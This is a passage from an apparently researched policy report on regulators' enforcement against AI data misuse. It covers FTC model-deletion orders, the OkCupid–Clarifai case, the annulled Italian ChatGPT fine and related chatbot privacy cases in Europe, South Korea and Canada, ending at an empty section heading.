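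## The FTC's model-deletion orders and whether other companies followed them

The Rytr order lasted only a year. An older series of FTC orders, which made companies delete AI models as well as data, is a better test of whether an order against one company guides others, because it has had longer to influence them. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. The name comes from monetary disgorgement, in which a wrongdoer gives up the profit. Weil (2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, making the same comparison.

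Earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. In his statement on Everalbum, Chopra complained that Google and Facebook had kept technology improved with unlawfully obtained data. According to JOLT Digest, Google had instead paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion.

### Six orders in four years

| Order | What the company allegedly did | What it had to delete | What was new |
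|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | Took Facebook users' data through an app that promised not to collect identifying details | The data and any work product, including algorithms, that came from it | The first order to cover algorithms |
| Everalbum, January 2021 | Applied face recognition to most users' photos without asking, and kept the photos of people who had left | Models developed with the app users' biometric data | A defined term, "Affected Work Product", that later orders reused |
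| WW and Kurbo, March 2022 | Collected children's data in a weight-loss app without proper notice to parents or their consent | Models developed with the children's data | The first use in a children's privacy case |
| Edmodo, May 2023 | Collected pupils' data through an online classroom without valid consent from parents or schools | Models developed with data collected that way | Use against a service sold to schools |
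| Ring, June 2023 | Let staff and contractors watch customers' home-security videos | The videos they had reviewed and annotated for research, and models developed from that work | A clause aimed at how staff had used the data |
| Rite Aid, December 2023 | Used inaccurate face recognition that led staff to accuse innocent shoppers | The photos and videos, and models derived from them | A duty to tell third parties to delete too |

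The FTC issued the first of these orders without Cambridge Analytica's agreement, though Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) calls it a settlement. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and, according to the Benton Institute, did not respond to the complaint. The FTC's *Final Order* granted an unopposed motion by the agency's own lawyers. It is the only one of the six orders to rest on a finding that the company broke the law.

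Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the deletion clause in the earlier order, which was against a company that no longer existed. Even the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), writing for specialists, said in June 2021 that Everalbum appeared to be the first case in which the FTC had required a company to delete work product derived from ill-gotten data.

Everalbum was an operating business, and its order attracted much more attention. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from users of its Ever app. This requirement went further than the violation, because it also covered models built with data from users who had consented. The company could keep those users' face embeddings, the strings of numbers that describe a face, but it had to delete any model built with their data.

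The Kurbo order is the oddest of the six. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not accused the company of training algorithms on the children's data or of misusing any model. No one had identified a model that the deletion clause would cover. The complaint's single count was about parental notice, consent and how long the company kept data. Even so, the FTC reported that all five commissioners voted to refer the case, and the Department of Justice reported Khan's announcement that the companies would have to "destroy any algorithms derived from" the data.

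A company with no such models loses nothing by agreeing to delete them, so Kurbo had little reason to object. But whoever drafted the next settlement could then reuse the clause, and a term can become standard this way without anyone contesting it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* treated the clause as a significant step. The definition in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* uses almost the same words as Everalbum's, though it covers only data collected without authorisation from parents or schools.

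The reason for deleting models was different in the Rite Aid case. Slaughter had argued that companies should not profit from data they had collected illegally. The pharmacy chain's main fault was using a system it had never properly tested, so deleting the models was more like recalling a faulty product than taking back a profit. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020, and did so more often in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Some of the matches were with people first recorded thousands of miles away. Staff followed customers, searched them and called the police.

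Most of the six companies also had little to lose by deleting their models. Cambridge Analytica had shut down. Everalbum had closed the Ever app before it settled. Edmodo suspended its US operations during the investigation, according to Willkie, and the Department of Justice suspended its $6 million penalty because the company could not pay. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and had last used the system in 2020. Ring, which Amazon owns, is the only one likely to have given up models it was still using. The orders are therefore weak evidence of whether a healthy AI company would agree to delete a product it depends on.

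### Why the whole model has to go

Each training example, such as a person's photo, slightly changes a great many of a model's weights, so nobody can point afterward to the weights that came from it. If a company later deletes the photo, the model works exactly as well as before. In *Algorithmic Destruction*, Li (2022) calls what remains in the model an "algorithmic shadow". She sees deleting the model as one way to deal with it, but warns that the remedy could be especially hard on small companies.

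Unlawfully obtained data may contribute very little to a model. Suppose a company trains a model worth $5 million on 10 million photos, 100,000 of which (1%) it obtained unlawfully. If every photo contributed equally, the company gained about $50,000 by breaking the law. It would lose that $50,000 under an order to give up unlawful profits, but an order to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with those photos would cost it the full $5 million, even if there had been only ten of them.

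Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) centres its critique on this. He accepts that deletion can deter companies and stop continuing harm, but thinks that in its present form it can be grossly disproportionate. He proposes that courts ask how much the company knew, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether a narrower order would work. The FTC can consider all this before it proposes a settlement, but the wording of an order leaves no room for a judgment about degree.

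One answer is that a penalty has to exceed the gain because most violations go undetected. If the company has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, the penalty must reach $1 million before breaking the law stops being worthwhile. Deletion costs five times that, which may be excessive but is no longer absurd.

A flat penalty also creates a bad incentive, which seems the more serious problem. A company that took 1% of its photos unlawfully loses its whole model, just like one that took all of them unlawfully. Once a company has used its first unlawful batch, the deletion clause gives it no further reason to stop.

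### Retraining, copies and proof

The $5 million figure holds only if the company cannot replace the model. If it knows which photos were unlawful, it can train a new one on the other 9.9 million, and the order only delays it and makes it pay for the computing. Everalbum, now called Paravision, seems to have managed this easily. Its first face-recognition release after it closed the app used none of the app's data, and Paravision reported error rates up to 36% lower than those of the version it had last sent for government testing. By then the company relied on public datasets, photos of its own staff and images bought from suppliers.

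This is encouraging for the remedy, but a face-recognition model is small. Training a leading language model can cost well over $100 million, and the developer may not have a record of where every document came from. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a way to reduce the retraining that a deletion requires, which is to split the training data into separate groups, train a component on each, and combine their answers. If the unlawful photos are all in one group out of twenty, the company retrains one component, but if they are scattered at random across all twenty, it has to retrain every component. The method therefore helps most when a company sorts data by source before it has any reason to suspect a problem.

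Models built from other models are harder to deal with. If a developer trains the forbidden model further on lawful data and sells the result, that is still a model developed in part with the unlawful photos. But the developer might instead train a second model to imitate the first one's answers, so that the second never processes a photo. Everalbum's order covered models developed "using" the biometric data, and a lawyer could argue that the imitation falls outside it. The Rite Aid order is harder to escape because it covers anything "derived in whole or in part" from the images. The Washington Legal Foundation had also asked whether a company must give up its intellectual property rights in a deleted algorithm or only its copies, which the Everalbum definition does not address.

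Outsiders have almost no way to check that a company has complied. Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could ask for records and interview willing staff. The order did not require an independent technical inspection. The public would normally have needed a freedom-of-information request to see the company's compliance report. The FTC agreed to publish it after a campaign described in World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

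In the report, Paravision covered deletion in one sentence, which said it had submitted statements confirming that it had deleted what the order required. It did not say how many models there had been or what they did, but it did say that the technology it sold had not been trained on the app's data. Mintz took the report to show that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. That is probably true, but the company was not selling the algorithms in question.

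A consent order binds the company that signed it, so copies held by other people are a further problem. The FTC tried to address this in its *Decision and Order* against Rite Aid. Within 60 days, the chain had to identify everyone outside government who had received the images or any model derived from them, send them the complaint, instruct them to delete everything and demand written confirmation. It also had to forward their replies to the FTC. The article *FTC’s Rite Aid Order* considered this extension to third parties the ground-breaking part. But the order only requires Rite Aid to ask for deletion. A supplier would not breach it merely by refusing, although the FTC would learn of the refusal. These steps do little once a model's weights have spread publicly.

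### Deletion after AMG Capital

In April 2021, three months after the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement, the U.S. Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering money. The case, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, concerned Scott Tucker, a payday lender who had misled borrowers about what their loans would cost. Lower courts had ordered him to pay about $1.27 billion under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to ask a court for a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction does not include money. The FTC can still seek refunds in other ways, for example when a company breaks one of its rules. If no rule was broken, it must usually win an administrative case first and then prove to a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

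Deletion became more attractive as a result. A deletion order requires a company to act rather than pay, so *AMG* does not obviously forbid it, and it can still cost the company more than a refund would. It also suits privacy cases, where the victims often used a free app and have no purchase price to recover. And an order to delete a model is precise, unlike the order to be "reasonable" that failed in *LabMD*.

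The FTC had already used the remedy twice before *AMG*, though, so the ruling cannot explain where it came from. The ruling also did not prevent companies from agreeing to pay. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) resolved a section 13(b) case against Ring, which agreed to pay $5.8 million, according to Hunton. The FTC could seek penalties from Kurbo and Edmodo because Congress allows fines for breaking the children's privacy rule.

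No court has ruled on a challenge to a deletion clause. The companies subject to one have chosen not to fight it, as companies did with the "reasonably designed" security programmes before *LabMD*. Slaughter based the power on the FTC's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. A company that had lost a whole model over 1% of its data would have a decent argument that the order was not reasonably tailored, and the reasoning of *AMG* suggests that judges may read the agency's remedies narrowly.

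### OkCupid and Clarifai

The most recent test of the remedy began in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the AI company Clarifai, told a founder of the dating site OkCupid by email that it must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data". Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC, OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, with location and other information, without restricting their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. The FTC opened an investigation after the *New York Times* reported on the data in 2019, and had to go to court to make OkCupid answer its questions.

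On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid data. On 16 April Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with anyone else.

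The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal information, or how their privacy controls work. The rest covers record-keeping, reports and monitoring. Nothing in the order requires anyone to delete a photo or a model. Clarifai is not a party to it, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of breaking the law.

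Clarifai may have deleted the models because six earlier orders had led AI companies to expect such orders. If so, this is the best evidence so far of a norm spreading, because no order required Clarifai to delete them. But at least two other explanations are plausible. Companies rarely send a regulator a formal certificate unasked, so the FTC may have requested the deletion privately. Clarifai may also have had little reason to keep the models, since they were trained on photos from 2014 and were probably worth very little by 2026. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows whether licensed or derived versions survive elsewhere.

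The FTC itself, however, left a deletion clause like Rite Aid's out of its OkCupid settlement, although the facts closely resembled Everalbum's. In both cases, a company let people's photos train face recognition, contrary to what it had told them. The clause could have required OkCupid to tell Clarifai to delete the photos and everything derived from them, and to pass on Clarifai's reply. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that this was the agency's first privacy action under Section 5 since Ferguson became chair, and that the order also lacks the privacy programme that many earlier ones required. Trahan said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place".

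One lenient settlement does not mean the FTC has abandoned the remedy. In January 2024, a month after the Rite Aid settlement, it used a similar remedy against the data broker X-Mode, and *FTC’s Rite Aid Order* compares the two cases. But companies that read FTC orders to learn their duties will have noticed that the latest one requires less.

### What companies did, and what happened in other fields

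Law firms warned companies about the orders. After the Kurbo settlement, Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* told companies that it was now "all the more imperative" to check how they collected data. After the Rite Aid order, Kilpatrick Townsend advised in-house lawyers to warn their colleagues about the risk of losing a model. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that industry should treat the Rite Aid order as "a baseline", The Record reported.

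Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers collected data differently after the orders. This would be hard to measure because six orders are too few for statistical analysis, developers do not publish full records of their training data, and many of them changed their practices in the same years because of copyright lawsuits and European privacy law. The best measurements of how one company's punishment affects others come from fields where inspectors visit thousands of sites.

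*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) studied press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From 2009, OSHA generally issued one whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of roughly $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are much alike apart from the publicity, so Johnson could compare what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each group. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations than they would otherwise have had, and injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release.

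In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found something similar for water pollution. They tracked how often more than 200 large US pulp and paper mills exceeded their pollution limits after the regulator had fined a mill in the same state. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds over the following year, and almost all of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined. The design is weaker than Johnson's because a state that starts fining mills may also be getting stricter in other ways.

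These results show that companies can respond strongly to a case that does not bind them, but they are weaker evidence about FTC orders. The mills reported their discharges regularly, so a manager who saw a neighbour fined knew that the regulator could see his own figures too. The FTC cannot see most of an AI developer's training data. The effect Johnson found was also strongest close to the workplace that OSHA had publicised, and his evidence suggests that employers were worried about how their own workers would react. It is hard to think of an equivalent for people whose photos are in a training set, since most of them will never know their photos were used.

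Shimshack and Ward also found that sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance. This is discouraging for the FTC's ordinary Section 5 settlements, which rarely carry a fine. A deletion order might work better if companies see losing a model as equivalent to a large fine, but so far they have had little reason to, because most of the six companies lost little.

### Invented citations after Mata v. Avianca

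A well-publicised punishment can also fail to stop the conduct. In Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca, his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 a New York federal judge, Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whom ChatGPT had named in the fake opinions. The case was reported around the world, and few American lawyers are likely to have missed it. Lawyers already had a duty to check what they told a court.

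Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions from around the world in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it contained more than 500 decisions, and it has kept growing. He was seeing perhaps two new cases a week early that year and two or three a day by the autumn.

The count does not show that the sanctions failed, because far more people were using AI to write legal documents by then. If AI-assisted filings increased twentyfold and those with fake citations increased tenfold, the share with fake citations would have halved. Judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for fake citations. Many of the offenders were representing themselves, so they may never have heard of Mata's lawyers. Nobody has the number of AI-assisted filings in each period, which would be needed to tell whether the case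 made people more careful.

It does show that a famous case and a clear duty are not enough to prevent frequent mistakes when a new tool makes them easy. AI developers are a much smaller group than litigants, and they have lawyers who read FTC orders, so few would break a norm out of ignorance. They are more likely to break one because they expect the FTC to act too late. In the OkCupid case, the settlement came more than eleven years after the transfer of the photos.

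## Whether rulings on chatbots and personal data have lasted

In Europe, data protection authorities have brought most of the early cases against chatbots, using the GDPR. The best known is Italy's case over ChatGPT, which led to a €15 million fine for OpenAI in 2024. A court annulled the fine in March 2026, three months after the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr. But OpenAI had already changed ChatGPT in 2023 to satisfy the Italian regulator.

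A case about a chatbot's use of personal data can have three separate results: the company changes its product, a regulator or court answers a legal question in a way that applies to other companies, and the penalty survives a challenge. In the cases so far, companies have nearly always changed something, but regulators and courts have rarely given answers that apply to other companies, and the largest penalty did not survive.

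### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no base in the EU, so any national authority could act on its own territory. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order temporarily forbidding OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy. OpenAI suspended the service there.

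On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. According to Chiara (2025), these included publishing a privacy policy that explained how ChatGPT used people's data. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training, and an age check.

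The article argues that OpenAI would not have done this voluntarily. The timing makes that hard to dispute for the product changes. The article also credits pressure from regulators across Europe with helping to push OpenAI into setting up a European office, but the dates fit that claim less well, since OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian block.

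The investigation carried on after ChatGPT returned. The Garante formally charged OpenAI in January 2024 and adopted its decision on 2 November. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach
- not shown that it had identified a legal ground for training its models before it began using people's data
- given people inadequate information about that use
- launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages
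- not carried out the media campaign ordered in April 2023

Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The finding about training was narrower than many headlines implied. The GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it complied, so a developer can break the rules by not choosing a legal ground in advance, even if a valid one was available. Upholding the fine might not have settled whether a developer may train a model on personal data taken from the web.

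OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. The judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 and released the guarantee.

### How an Irish subsidiary undid an Italian fine

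Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company with an EU establishment deals mainly with one lead authority, though the others can object to that authority's draft decisions. On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. This was 20 days after the Garante charged OpenAI and more than eight months before it fined the company.

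The GDPR has no express rule on what happens to a pending case when the company acquires a European base. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, said in a 2019 opinion that the case should move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision.

The Garante thought this applied only to violations that were still going on. It relied on a passage in the opinion saying that the problem concerned "mainly" continuing violations. It had sent Ireland the material on those and kept the ones it considered finished. The distinction made sense for the late breach notification, because the 72 hours OpenAI had to report the breach seem to have run out before its Irish subsidiary existed.

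According to the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), "mainly" does not mean "only", and the passage merely reflected that a company is more likely to move during a long violation than a short one. Colla also objected, on practical grounds, that if the regulator's authority depended on how long a violation had lasted, a court would have to examine the violation before deciding whether the regulator was entitled to bring the case. Several authorities might also end up with parts of the same dispute. Other regulators investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

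The GDPR lets a national authority act alone in some circumstances, such as when a matter substantially affects people only in its own country or when it needs to take urgent temporary measures. Colla found that none of these exceptions applied. She accepted OpenAI's first ground and therefore did not consider the other nine, so she never ruled on whether the training was lawful, whether OpenAI should have checked users' ages, or whether the €15 million fine was too high.

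### Whether anyone can still bring the case

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the original allegations, writing in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga are much less sure. They argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the DPC's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so that authority may not cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If so, nobody can now penalise OpenAI for the way it launched ChatGPT.

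For training, the gap is probably smaller than that, because OpenAI has kept training models since February 2024 and the DPC can examine its current training. The gap matters more for the unreported breach, a single failure in 2023. Under the 2019 opinion, a pending case transfers to the new lead authority, which suggests that Ireland receives the whole case. But Colla did not explain how that would work for conduct with no Irish connection, and Christakis and Monga think the EU Court of Justice may have to decide.

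The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is an example of how a company could exploit the ruling. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no EU establishment. If it set one up and got it recognised a month before one of them issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this a "playbook" for companies from outside Europe. There is no finding that OpenAI followed such a plan. It incorporated its European subsidiary four days after the breach, which looks suspicious, but it had probably been planning a European office before then.

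The tactic also has limits. A company that exists only on paper does not count as an establishment. A regulator can still impose a temporary ban in an emergency, and it may be able to use a law outside the one-stop-shop. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta's Irish company €805 million for looking through photos and videos on Android phones without consent, as Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports. The DPC leads on Meta under the GDPR, but the Garante used a section of Italy's own privacy code that protects information stored on people's devices. That section would not help much against a developer that collects its training data from public websites.

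The Garante could still appeal the ChatGPT ruling to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. No appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026, though the Garante may have filed one without announcing it. For now, the ruling is a first-instance decision by a single judge, and no other court has to follow it.

A court can also annul a fine without overturning the legal finding behind it. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but held that the regulator had not properly considered fault or proportionality before setting the penalty. Other advertisers therefore still learned something about their duties from that case, whereas other AI developers learned from the Rome case mainly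 when to open a European office.

These two cases don't show that most European privacy fines are overturned. PPC Land cites an estimate that regulators have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, about €2.8 billion of that total. Amazon's fine and a €1.2 billion fine that Meta is appealing would account for about €1.9 billion of the €2.8 billion. Companies fight the largest fines hardest, and many of those appeals may fail.

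### Replika and Character.AI

The Garante had blocked the chatbot Replika two months before it blocked ChatGPT. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, lets people create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. In February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing specific risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

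On 10 April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. The regulator's announcement, Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), describes three main violations as of the date of the block. Luka had not identified its legal grounds for using people's data, its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects, and it did not check anyone's age, either at registration or later, although it said that Replika was not for minors. Luka had since added an age check, but the Garante's technical tests found that the check still had several faults. The Garante also ordered the company to comply with the GDPR.

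The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika, asking what kinds of data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had removed or disguised people's identities. The Garante does not appear to have published a result. As in the ChatGPT case, it punished the company for what was missing when the product was on sale and left the harder questions about training for later.

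Luka could have halved the fine by paying within 60 days, according to *Luka Inc*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR penalties. A note on the Garante's announcement says an appeal was pending, and there seems to be no public report of its outcome. The case could be more informative than OpenAI's. The EDPB's *AI*, a summary of the decision, classifies it as a national case, and Luka does not appear to have had an EU establishment. If it had none, Luka cannot win with OpenAI's argument, and the court may have to decide whether the violations happened.

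The Garante's next fine for a chatbot company was much smaller. Character.AI lets users, including minors, talk to invented characters. In July 2026 the Garante fined its developer €158,000. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante found the company had given users inadequate information, had weak age checks, and was late in assessing privacy risks and appointing an EU representative. The company had made some corrections during the inquiry. The Garante told it to improve its age checks, stop blocked minors from immediately registering again, and make minors' accounts private by default.

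Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* lists the GDPR articles that the company broke, and the one on legal grounds for using data is not among them. The fine should therefore be easier to defend than the one against OpenAI, but other developers can learn even less from it about training.

### Ireland's interventions over Grok and Meta

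The DPC has obtained large changes to AI training without fining anyone. In August 2024 it applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X agreed to stop the processing permanently, and the case ended in September.

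The undertaking came quickly but settled little. It covered only posts that X had collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and because X agreed to it, no judge decided whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, so it evidently did not think the undertaking had resolved the matter.

The DPC did not take Meta to court over its plan to train its models on what adults posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. After intensive discussions with the DPC, Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause the plan, and the pause lasted almost a year. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that when Meta started training in May 2025, it had written clearer notices, made it easier to object, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's answers.

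Meta was still able to train on the data. Whether that counts as success depends on what one thinks the GDPR requires. Anyone who believes that training needs each person's consent would say the DPC negotiated better terms for something unlawful. The closest a court has come to deciding whether the training is lawful was in May 2025, when a higher regional court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta. In urgent proceedings, the judges took the preliminary view that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries.

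### What Opinion 28/2024 settled

During Meta's pause, the DPC asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI models in general. The EDPB answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, the first guidance on the subject agreed by all the EU's data protection authorities.

The EDPB concluded that a finished model can still contain personal data, so the GDPR may still apply after training ends. Developers had argued that it stops applying then because a model is only a set of numbers. To show that a model is anonymous, a developer must establish that the chance of extracting people's data from it, or obtaining the data through queries, is insignificant. The authorities must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

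The opinion also allows a developer to rely on legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test. The developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, the data must be necessary for that interest, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who writes a public post may expect strangers to read it without expecting a company to train a chatbot on it. Safeguards such as an easy way to object can help the developer pass.

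The EDPB also considered what happens if a developer trained a model unlawfully. A company that uses someone else's model should make appropriate checks on how the developer built it. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation does not necessarily make later use of it unlawful. Otherwise an authority can order a remedy, which may include deleting the model, so European regulators have, in principle, their own version of algorithmic disgorgement.

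This answer is general but conditional, so two authorities could apply the same test to the same model and disagree about what its users expected. According to PPC Land (2026), an analysis of 19 guidelines and regulatory actions published in March 2026 found deep disagreement about the legal grounds for training, despite an apparent consensus.

Opinion 28/2024 may still carry more weight than its non-binding status suggests. The 2019 opinion that decided the OpenAI case was not binding either, but Colla described it as soft law, an authoritative guide for judges and regulators, and annulled a €15 million fine because the Garante had misread it. A court could treat Opinion 28/2024 the same way if a company ignored it. So the intervention over Meta, which ended without a penalty, has given other developers more guidance on training than the only fine for a generative AI launch.

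### Rulings in South Korea and Canada

South Korea ruled on chatbot training data almost two years before Italy acted. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. It quickly became popular, then began making hateful remarks about minorities and repeating what looked like real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it after about three weeks and said it would destroy the chatbot's database and model.

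Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Lee Luda on private messages that people had submitted to its other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations for signs of affection. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The Commission found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without properly removing identifying details. The company's privacy policy had mentioned developing "new services", but the Commission held that people who agreed to this could not have expected a chatbot to learn from their private messages, so they had not validly consented.

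Other companies could use that answer immediately, because many privacy policies contain similarly vague phrases. The Commission then issued a privacy checklist for AI developers, and Scatter Lab released a new version of Lee Luda in 2022. No court appears to have overturned the fine, which was small enough that an appeal might have cost more than it saved. However, the decision covers only data that a company obtained from its own users. It offers little guidance on text collected from the open web, where the developer has no agreement with the people concerned.

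Canada's investigation took much longer. Its federal privacy commissioner began investigating ChatGPT in April 2023, within days of the Italian block, and three provincial regulators joined the next month. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start. That finding addresses OpenAI's original conduct much more directly than anything the Rome court decided.

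Under Canada's private-sector privacy law, the federal commissioner cannot impose a fine or issue a binding order. A binding order has to come from the Federal Court, which considers the matter afresh. OpenAI therefore has no federal penalty to overturn, and the finding may last partly because it has few direct consequences. It still shows other developers how Canadian regulators understand consent, much as an FTC complaint shows what the agency will object to.

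### What pressure can achieve without a precedent

| Case | Did the company change the product? | Did anyone give a general legal answer? | Did the penalty stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Yes, within weeks of the block | No; the court decided only which regulator could act | No, annulled in March 2026 |
| Replika, Italy | Yes, but its age check was still faulty in 2025 | Only the regulator's findings | Unknown; appeal pending when last reported |
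| Character.AI, Italy | Yes, partly during the inquiry | Only the regulator's findings, with none on legal grounds for training | No challenge reported |
| Grok, Ireland | Yes, for about three months of posts | No | None imposed |
| Meta AI, Ireland | Yes, after a pause of almost a year | Yes, in Opinion 28/2024, though much depends on the facts | None imposed |
| Lee Luda, South Korea | Yes, withdrawn and later relaunched | Yes, on consent to "new services" | Apparently |
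| ChatGPT, Canada | Unclear how far the inquiry changed it | A regulator's finding on consent | No federal fine possible |

The norm that the Garante created in 2023 may have survived the annulment in Rome. OpenAI added its privacy notice, objection form and age check 19 months before the fine, because it wanted to return to the Italian market. The emergency ban that led to these changes also had a stronger legal basis than the fine, since OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante imposed the ban. The judge accepted that even the formal proceedings of January 2024 had begun lawfully.

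But a change to one company's product becomes a norm only if other companies make similar changes before a regulator contacts them, and the record on this is poor. The Garante's blocks of Replika and ChatGPT in early 2023 were widely reported, so other chatbot companies could have known that it expected age checks. More than three years later, it was still finding fault with Character.AI's age checks. X started using Europeans' posts to train Grok over a year after OpenAI had been forced to let people opt out of training, and the DPC still had to go to court. These examples leave out companies that quietly complied, because regulators chose which cases to pursue, but they show that two famous interventions were not enough to make the expected conduct routine.

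Pressure seems to work best on features that are easy for a company to add and for a regulator to check. Anyone can open an app and see whether it asks for a date of birth, but outsiders can't easily see what went into a model. A developer that conceded its training was unlawful might also have to delete the model. Scatter Lab promised to destroy its model, but it was a small company in the middle of a scandal. OpenAI and Meta kept training their models, but changed what they told people and how people could object.

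Negotiated changes, like FTC settlements, leave the law untested in court. They also depend on the company wanting to stay in the market. The Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data in January 2025, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. Keeping an uncooperative company out of Italy is a useful power for a regulator, but the ban was a poor way to set a standard because it didn't make the company change its practices.

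The Rome ruling could weaken this kind of pressure, because companies negotiate partly to avoid a fine. If they think they can defeat a fine by opening an office in Dublin at the right time, they have less reason to make major concessions. Regulators have more reason to use emergency bans early and settle quickly, since a long investigation may end with nothing. Both changes would lead to more informal agreements and fewer decisions on the merits.

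So pressure without legal precedent has produced a partial norm about how companies present chatbots to the public, but almost none about whether they may train on people's data without asking. The second question needs an answer that companies cannot negotiate away. It could come from the DPC's inquiry into Grok, the Replika appeal or EU legislators, who may act first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make clear that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. If legislators adopt the proposal, a general rule will settle much of what the early cases left open, more or less on the terms the companies wanted.

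## Whether the cases that get decided represent the wider problem

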